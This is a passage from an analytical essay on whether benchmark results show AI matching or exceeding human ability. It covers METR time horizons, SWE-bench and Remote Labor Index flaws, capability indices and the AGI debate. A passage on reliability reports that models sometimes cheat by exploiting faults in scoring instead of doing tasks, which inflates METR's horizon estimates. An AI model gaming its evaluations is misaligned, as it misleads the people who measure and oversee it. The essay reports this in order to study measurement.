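This doesn't show that Gemini had memorised the answers, since the official puzzles are private. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation worries that a developer can generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the results. The model would then be good at the puzzles, but its score would no longer show how well it handles something unfamiliar. Many of the human testers, by contrast, were seeing such puzzles for the first time. To guard against such training, the foundation kept most of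 the ARC-AGI-3 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

Programming benchmarks have had worse problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs, and a model solves one if its fix passes automatic tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 80% in December 2025. Two months later, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training.

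About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Their tests can reject a good programmer's repair because it differs from the original, while a model that remembers the original from a leaked problem can still pass. The two faults therefore don't cancel out, and a high score might reflect memory more than skill. The benchmark also has no human baseline, because its problems come from repairs that developers made in the course of their work, so it could never have shown that AI programs better than people.

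Other benchmarks have problems too. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the results of Epoch AI's latest benchmark reviews. One benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four others had too little public information for Epoch to judge.

### Using a computer and doing paid work

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an AI system can complete tasks on a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken 75 minutes.

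Computer science students completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld. Astra's result on the second version can't be compared with that figure, because the tasks are different and nobody knows how the students would have done on them. Astra is better at this than its predecessor, but it remains unclear whether it is better than an office worker.

OpenAI's GDPval compares AI with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each field judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 met that standard 70.9% of the time, working more than eleven times as fast as the professionals at less than 1% of the cost. However, the company claimed expert-level performance only on "well-specified" tasks. More recently, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra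 on a new internal version of GDPval. That result compares one AI model with another, so it does not show how either compares with professionals.

AI systems score far lower on the Remote Labor Index, which uses a similar standard. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, an average of at least 25 hours each. Human evaluators decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as acceptable as the paid freelancer's.

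*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark on which the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects.

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval's tasks, but on only 2.5% of the freelance projects. Both results could be accurate, because many freelance projects require specialised software and several kinds of file that have to fit together, and one bad component can ruin the whole delivery.

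A client might ask for a ring with a new stone and expect both a 3D model and realistic pictures. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were too crude for professional work. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was bare and misshapen.

The evaluators caught this by opening the files. An AI judge developed by the Center for AI Safety scored the work much more leniently, giving GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9% when human evaluators gave it 6.3%. It did rank the models in nearly the right order, so AI judges may be good enough to show which model is better, but not how close any model is to a professional.

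How long a project took a person was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. Current models finish in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours, including certain kinds of coding and digital art, but fail at some that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

The Remote Labor Index may also be a little unfair to AI. It effectively fixes the human success rate at 100%, because the professional's own work is the standard. A second freelancer with the same brief would probably fall short of the first on some projects. Without a score for second freelancers, it is hard to say how much of the remaining 84% reflects a real gap, though most of it does, judging by the ring and bathroom examples.

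The benchmark could also overstate how close AI is to replacing workers. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. Employees often have to work out what the task is and which colleague has a file they need.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, completing on average 65% of what the marking scheme required. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, which included newer versions of both, none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

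Scoring 65% falls well short of doing 65% of the job, since fixing an article with two sections right and one wrong may take an editor as long as writing it. But Epoch is one small organisation marking AI against its own expectations. Its staff are good judges because they know the work well, though they may also prefer their own way of doing things.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers far more occupations. In over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, spanning more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, AI improved gradually on most tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. A leap like Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly AI is catching up with people at work.

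None of these results is evidence about physical work. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that freelancers can deliver as computer files, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could fix a sink or lift a patient out of bed.

### Results by ability

| Ability | People in the comparison | Result | Standing of AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olympiad mathematics** | The best school students from each country | AI has reached gold-medal standard | Level with the best or close to it | The contestants are not professional mathematicians |
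| **Contest programming, 2025** | University teams of three | AI solved 12 problems, the best team 11 | Ahead | AI can make many attempts at once |
| **Persuasion by text** | Laypeople, elite debaters and canvassers | AI moved opinion by 13.9 points, coached debaters by 9.7 | Ahead, but level at human speed | Strangers typing, and most of the effect faded |
| **Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2)** | Members of the public, averaging about 60% | Leading models score higher | Ahead | Models have probably trained on similar puzzles |
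| **Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3)** | Members of the public who completed each level | Astra scored 99.9% with its maker's memory features and 62.7% without them | Ahead with those features | Fixed rules, and a much higher cost per game |
| **Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified)** | None | GPT-5.2 scored 80% | Unclear | Faulty tests and leaked problems |
| **Using a computer (OSWorld 2.0)** | None given with the reported scores | Astra scored 72.6% | Unclear | The students' score comes from an older test |
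| **Well-specified office tasks (GDPval)** | Professionals in 44 occupations | GPT-5.2 matched or beat them 70.9% of the time | Level or ahead | Reported by OpenAI, and the tasks are self-contained |
| **Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index)** | The freelancers who did the original work | Fable 5 matched or beat them 15.8% of the time | Behind | No score for a second freelancer |
| **Work at Epoch AI** | The standard expected of its employees | None of the six models met it | Behind | One employer and few tasks |
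| **Physical work** | None | Not covered by these tests | Unclear | Every test took place on a computer |

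## How fast capability is growing, and what the speed shows

Noah Smith bases his claim that people are losing their place as the smartest beings on Earth partly on a steeply rising graph from METR. He writes that until recently AI could not work on a task for long, and he takes the graph as evidence that this weakness is disappearing. AI models went from jobs that take a few minutes in 2023 to jobs that take half a day in early 2026. Other people infer from this that year-long jobs might come next, and growth this fast can look to them like proof that AI belongs in a category of its own.

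### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. "Length" means how long the task takes a skilled person, however quickly the AI works. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure because it is hard to tell what an ordinary benchmark score means in the real world. METR calculates it in four steps:

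1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. It then averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean so that a few very slow attempts count for less.
2. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
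4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic regression, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write it is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from ten hours to twenty.

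A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

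METR's task times come from skilled people who are new to the task. A programmer who has worked on the same software for years might finish much sooner. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as something a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

### From minutes to hours

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
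| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| **o3** | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| **GPT-5** | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| **Claude Mythos Preview (early version)** | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable |

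The first five rows come from estimates that METR (2026) published in January, when it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twelve times the bottom. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to say how much further its abilities went.

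METR also knows least about the long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the others.

Even a noisy measurement can show that a forecast was wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered that forecast much too conservative, although in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

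### How long a doubling takes

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 figures show a similar doubling time for that period, 196 days. But the doubling time was 131 days, a little over four months, for the trend since 2023, and 89 days for the trend since 2024.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the set of tasks. For the period since 2023, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days. The new tasks gave 131 days, mainly because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

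In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), statistician William Fithian gives another reason for caution. He reanalysed METR's data without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

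Models passed through most of this easy stretch in 2024. METR put GPT-4o, from May of that year, at about 6 minutes, and Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, from December. A trend line that starts in 2024 includes this jump, so the 89-day doubling time probably overstates how fast AI was improving. But the easy stretch cannot explain all of the fast growth. The horizon went from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about twelve for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling every three and a half months. Using the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 would make that five months.

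Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that no person completed. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. For example, if every task really took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

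### Extrapolating to a year's work

A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year. To get from 12 hours to 2,000, the horizon would have to double 7.4 times. The table starts from Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Doubling time | Time for 7.4 doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **89 days** | 1.8 years | Late 2027 |
| **4 months** | 2.5 years | Mid-2028 |
| **7 months** | 4.3 years | Mid-2030 |

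The 12-hour starting point is also uncertain. With a doubling time of four months, the date would be autumn 2027 if the starting point were 66 hours, and the end of 2028 if it were 5.3 hours.

The extrapolation also assumes the trend will continue for years, with enough money, computing power and new ideas to sustain it. METR found in 2025 that an exponential curve fitted its data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, but it notes that a curve that eventually levels off also looks exponential at first, so the data so far cannot show when the trend will end.

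A more doubtful assumption is that a year-long project differs from a two-hour task only in length. METR uses "1,000-hour task" to mean work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. It does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, since a thousand people could do them at once. Real projects of that length usually also involve colleagues, changes of plan and disagreements about what counts as finished. Timing even one person on a 2,000-hour task would take a year, and by then, at four months per doubling, the horizon would have grown eightfold.

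Finally, these dates are for a 50% success rate, so a company that gave a model a year's work would have only an even chance of getting what it asked for.

### Reliability, cheating and real work

At 80% success, horizons are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique from November 2026, puts Claude Mythos Preview's at about four hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take nine doublings, which would last until early 2029 if each took four months. METR has not measured a 99% horizon, and doing so would require many more very short tasks. But the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

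Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. METR looks for runs in which a model exploits a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such runs. The lowest figure counts cheating as failure, which is sensible because the model didn't do the work, but it could be too low if the model could have done some of those tasks without cheating. The range covers more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

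METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of its own peers. METR acknowledges the first problem. Its tasks have clear goals that software can check, and it found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents on real internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to those two groups gives a very rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This horizon is far shorter than METR's, but it doubles about every five months, which is not much slower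 than METR's.

The results at 80% success are much less impressive. Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Projecting METR's trend gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on the benchmark, it would lag the benchmark by less than two years, but Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October. OpenAI's agents seem to have improved at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

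Some of this may come from changes in the tasks people assign. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

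In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

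The horizon in one field can also be a poor predictor of the horizon in another. METR's follow-up paper, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), examined whether the trend held outside software, including in self-driving and general computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by factors of hundreds or more across all economically valuable tasks.

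### A test used up in fourteen months

Other test makers share METR's shortage of hard tasks. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, and its Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer be used to tell strong models apart.

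The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems overall. But the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if errors had caused 42% of the first model's correct answers to be marked wrong, its true score would have been only about 9%.

It is much harder to say how fast AI was improving during those fourteen months. A slight improvement could take a model from solving none of a test's problems to solving all of them if they were equally difficult, but might add only a few points if their difficulty varied widely. A percentage score therefore depends on how the designers chose the problems as well as on the models.

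In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best scores on other tests had also risen since the start of that year. They had gone from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath as a whole, from 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from over 100 fields), and from 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions). The GPQA Diamond gain was the smallest in percentage points, but it removed two fifths of the remaining errors.

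Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, observes that lasting benchmarks have become hard to build. Older ones compared specialised programs with ordinary people, while newer ones often compare general-purpose models with experts. He doubts that the difficulty is only a quirk of measurement, because practical uses of AI have grown quickly too. That seems right, but a benchmark that has become too easy for AI is better evidence that AI has improved than of how fast it improved.

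### Combining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this problem by letting harder benchmarks take over when easier ones are used up. Its method resembles the one that exam boards use to compare students who took different papers. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The model's expected score is then:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

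A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that most closely reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link them. For example, if one model took only an easy test and another only a hard one, the scores of models that took both show how the two tests compare.

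Epoch then chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These numbers are arbitrary, like degrees Fahrenheit. A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than GPT-5, just as a day at 55°F is not 10% hotter than one at 50°F.

Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two rates cover different periods and models, so the difference is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

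The index is a useful summary, but a high score does not mean that a model is ready for a particular job. Its two top-scoring models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were among those that fell short in Hong's test at Epoch. In addition, few of the index's benchmarks measure work that is hard to score automatically.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% horizon on METR's graph corresponds to about five points on the index. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Under this rule, linear growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon measured in hours.

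### From speed to kind

Someone who wants to get from these trends to the claim that AI is a different kind of event might argue as follows:

1. AI's abilities are growing much faster than earlier technologies improved.
2. A technology that improves that much faster is a different kind of event.
3. Therefore AI is a different kind of event.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for half a century, increasing more than ten-million-fold. The cost of sequencing a human genome once fell about as fast as METR's horizon now grows. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, it dropped from about $7 million in late 2007 to about $30,000 three years later, halving every four to five months. Cheap sequencing transformed parts of biology and medicine, but hardly anyone compares it with the origin of complex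 cells.

These speeds are also hard to compare because AI's abilities have no natural unit. Dollars and transistors mean the same thing in any year, but a point on Epoch's index is defined by a statistical model. Replacing every score with its square root would keep the models in the same order but make the trend seem to slow down. Hours are a more natural unit, but Fithian's result shows that equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard steps.

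The second premise fails even if AI is improving faster than anything before it, because an exponential curve has no break that would mark where an ordinary technology turned into something else. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from one minute to two takes as long as going from 50 hours to 100.

A sudden change in the rate, such as the one METR reported at Anthropic, would be more interesting. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a line through the scores of Anthropic's models that gets steeper around October 2025. But even if the bend were clear, we would need to know what caused it to tell whether it matters for the first claim. The cost of genome sequencing, for example, fell steadily until 2008, then much faster because laboratories switched to a new method.

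In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) suspect that benchmark curves cannot show whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget". Budgets have grown. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

Many people who find the speed alarming make a different argument. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She is worried about the feedback loop in AI research, since the present growth rate alone would not produce superintelligence that soon.

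A better reply is that a smooth curve can cross an important threshold. A nuclear reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, slightly less than one further fission, and grows if it causes slightly more. An engineer can switch between the two by moving a control rod a short distance. Similarly, AI could improve steadily for decades and still change the world abruptly when it became better than people at their work.

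In chess, for example, computers had been getting stronger for decades before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the match mattered whether or not their progress sped up that year. Soon afterwards, anyone who wanted the best available move relied on a computer instead of a person. The change was permanent but mostly confined to chess. A similar change across most paid work would have far greater consequences, whether it took AI three years or thirty.

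This reply shows that a trend can be steady while what people are needed for changes suddenly. But then the threshold supports the claim of a difference in kind, and the speed only affects when AI reaches it. METR's graph doesn't show where the threshold is, because it has no line for human ability. A 16-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. Judging whether the model is better than that person would also require counting how often people fail at the same tasks, and METR has timed people on very few tasks that long.

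## Whether the results add up to general intelligence

No single benchmark can show whether an AI system has general intelligence at the human level. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, because nobody can test every mental ability. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a few tests give a fair idea of their other abilities. Researchers have found the same pattern in AI models. Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and argue that models have already reached that level.

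### The common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is probably also better than average at imagining how a shape looks from behind. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores line up perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means they show no tendency to rise together. People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average.

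Spearman proposed that one factor, which he called *g* for general intelligence, lay behind the overlap. In the simplest version:

score on a test = λ × g + everything else

Scores and *g* are both measured in standard deviations from the average. A test's loading, λ, describes how closely its scores follow *g*. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and λ² is the share of the variation in a test's scores that *g* accounts for. If every test has a loading of 0.7, every pair of tests correlates at 0.49, and *g* accounts for 49% of the variation. In people, *g* typically accounts for 40% to 50%.

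Psychologists still disagree about whether the cause is one underlying capacity or many separate skills that overlap or help each other develop. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence* quotes the researcher Rogier Kievit saying that the meaning of *g* is "still very much up for debate".

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a common factor behind AI models' scores on different tests. They took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-copies until 591 were left, and compared their scores on 12 tests of subjects such as common sense, school mathematics, history and medicine. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. The tests' average loading on the common factor (their correlation with it) was 0.81, so the factor accounted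 for about 66% of the variation in scores, more than in people.

Some of this may come from the choice of tests. None of them covered spatial ability, and scores on similar tests naturally correlate. Many also had hundreds of questions, which makes scores more consistent, and models don't get tired halfway through. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests.

Scores on newer benchmarks are also correlated. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension captures about half the variation across recent benchmarks. The author could not interpret a much weaker second dimension until a colleague recognised it as the pattern of Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at acting as agents but relatively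 poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

Release dates exaggerate the correlation between scores on different benchmarks, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because both rise with age. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured this effect in 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. A common factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and for 77% after he removed the part of each score that the release date predicted. So release dates don't explain most of the factor, at least in this small sample. The factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from the year to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group had only four models,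 far too few to establish a trend.

Epoch AI describes two situations that could produce these correlations. In the "deep" case, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" case, they have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but high scores would be good evidence about untested abilities only in the deep case. Epoch AI takes the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

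### Why the factor does not place AI on the human scale

If three models score 10, 20 and 30 on one test and 15, 25 and 35 on another, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. They would still be perfectly correlated if every score were 60 points higher, because a correlation depends only on how the models compare with each other. A strong common factor could therefore appear among models that are all worse than a young child, or all better than any scientist.

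Ilić and Gignac cite studies that also found a common factor in dogs, orang-utans and deer. Gignac has suggested that AGI should refer to this pattern of correlations at any level of ability, just as a person of low intelligence still has general intelligence. By that definition, quite weak models could have AGI, but AI companies are promising their investors more capable systems than that.

A test can compare models with people only if a given score indicates the same level of ability in both. Psychologists call this condition *measurement invariance*. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that it has not been established for AI, because human tests were calibrated on people.

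Medical students who pass their exams have usually also spent time with patients, so a good mark predicts that they will notice when somebody looks seriously ill, even though the exam doesn't test this directly. A model that learned medicine from text could get the same mark without having that skill. People can also underestimate a model, if it fails a test because of the format and they conclude that it lacks the ability.

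The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab nevertheless tried to put people and models on one scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) explains that a single index could not fit the data, because most people do nearly perfectly on some abstract puzzles and little better than guessing on doctoral-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The researchers used four groups of abilities instead.

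| Abilities | Typical tests | Best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluid intelligence** | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| **Scientific knowledge and reasoning** | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group, including committees of experts |
| **Work as an agent** | Remote Labor Index, software repairs | About level with a skilled generalist |
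| **Older question-answering** | Reading and general science questions | Unclear, since nobody had tested recent models on them |

These placings are rough. The researchers had only 6% of the scores needed to cover every person and model on every benchmark, so they had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. In four of their ten runs, the best models placed below the average person on fluid intelligence. The researchers also note that the models' lead in science owes a lot to breadth of recall. Skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would get 25%. This shows that they had not studied the subjects, but it is a poor measure of how well they think.

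### What the benchmarks measure

A test's *construct validity* is how well it measures the ability it is said to measure. A spelling test read aloud in a noisy room has poor construct validity because it partly measures hearing.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these articles, 78% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a third of the articles included a human baseline for comparison, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Just over half gave any evidence of construct validity.

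The other benchmarks may still be valid, though nobody had made the case that they are. But some problems are easy to miss. In a mathematics competition that bans calculators, the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on those questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks' labels match how their results agree. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they did not. The accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. Developers often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark.

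Desai and colleagues' results could mean that the tests don't distinguish between different abilities, or that those abilities are not very separate in AI models. Either way, wins on ten differently named benchmarks may provide much less than ten independent pieces of evidence that a model is good at many things.

### The argument that AGI has arrived

In 2023, before he and two other writers described intelligence as a social achievement, Blaise Agüera y Arcas made a different claim with Peter Norvig. Their *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argued that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, although they invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. In a post that the Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig* reproduces, Norvig said that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived", and compared it to powered flight, which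 arrived in 1903 although aviation was not yet solved.

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a fuller case in the journal *Nature*. Johnson summarises it for the University of California, where the four work. Together, the two essays support an argument along these lines:

1. General intelligence is competence across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance within them.
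2. Individual people have it, although they make mistakes, cannot do everything and rarely make revolutionary discoveries. An AI system therefore doesn't have to be perfect, universal or superhuman either.
3. It doesn't need a body or a human way of thinking.
4. People judge each other's intelligence by what they can do, and should judge AI in the same way.
5. Frontier language models converse convincingly, win olympiad gold medals, solve doctoral-level problems in several fields and show competent creative and practical reasoning.
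6. Therefore they have general intelligence in the sense in which individual people have it.

The argument's main strength is that it rules out double standards. Anyone who says that a model lacks general intelligence because it has never made a great discovery would have to say the same about nearly all people.

Kelly would object to the first premise, since he argues in The Technium that people don't have general-purpose minds. He sees human intelligence as a very specific kind that evolved to help our species survive. Chen and his colleagues can accept this, because they compare AI only with individual people. "General" then means roughly as broad as a person, and the main issue is whether models are that broad.

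### Mistakes and missing memories

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in a long line of people who announced success too early. In the 1960s, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought one summer would be enough to solve computer vision. Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable because of how they work, and that more data will not fix this.

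Agüera y Arcas and Norvig regard fixing every flaw, including the ones people share, as a different project from building AGI. Chen and his colleagues add that people have false memories and biased judgement and are still intelligent. Intelligence therefore doesn't require perfection, but the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. A tired accountant, for example, may add up a column wrongly but is unlikely to invent a client. Ilić and Gignac note that models sometimes make mistakes that even people of fairly low ability would avoid. Such mistakes make a model's successes a worse guide to what it will do next, though they don't prove that it lacks intelligence.

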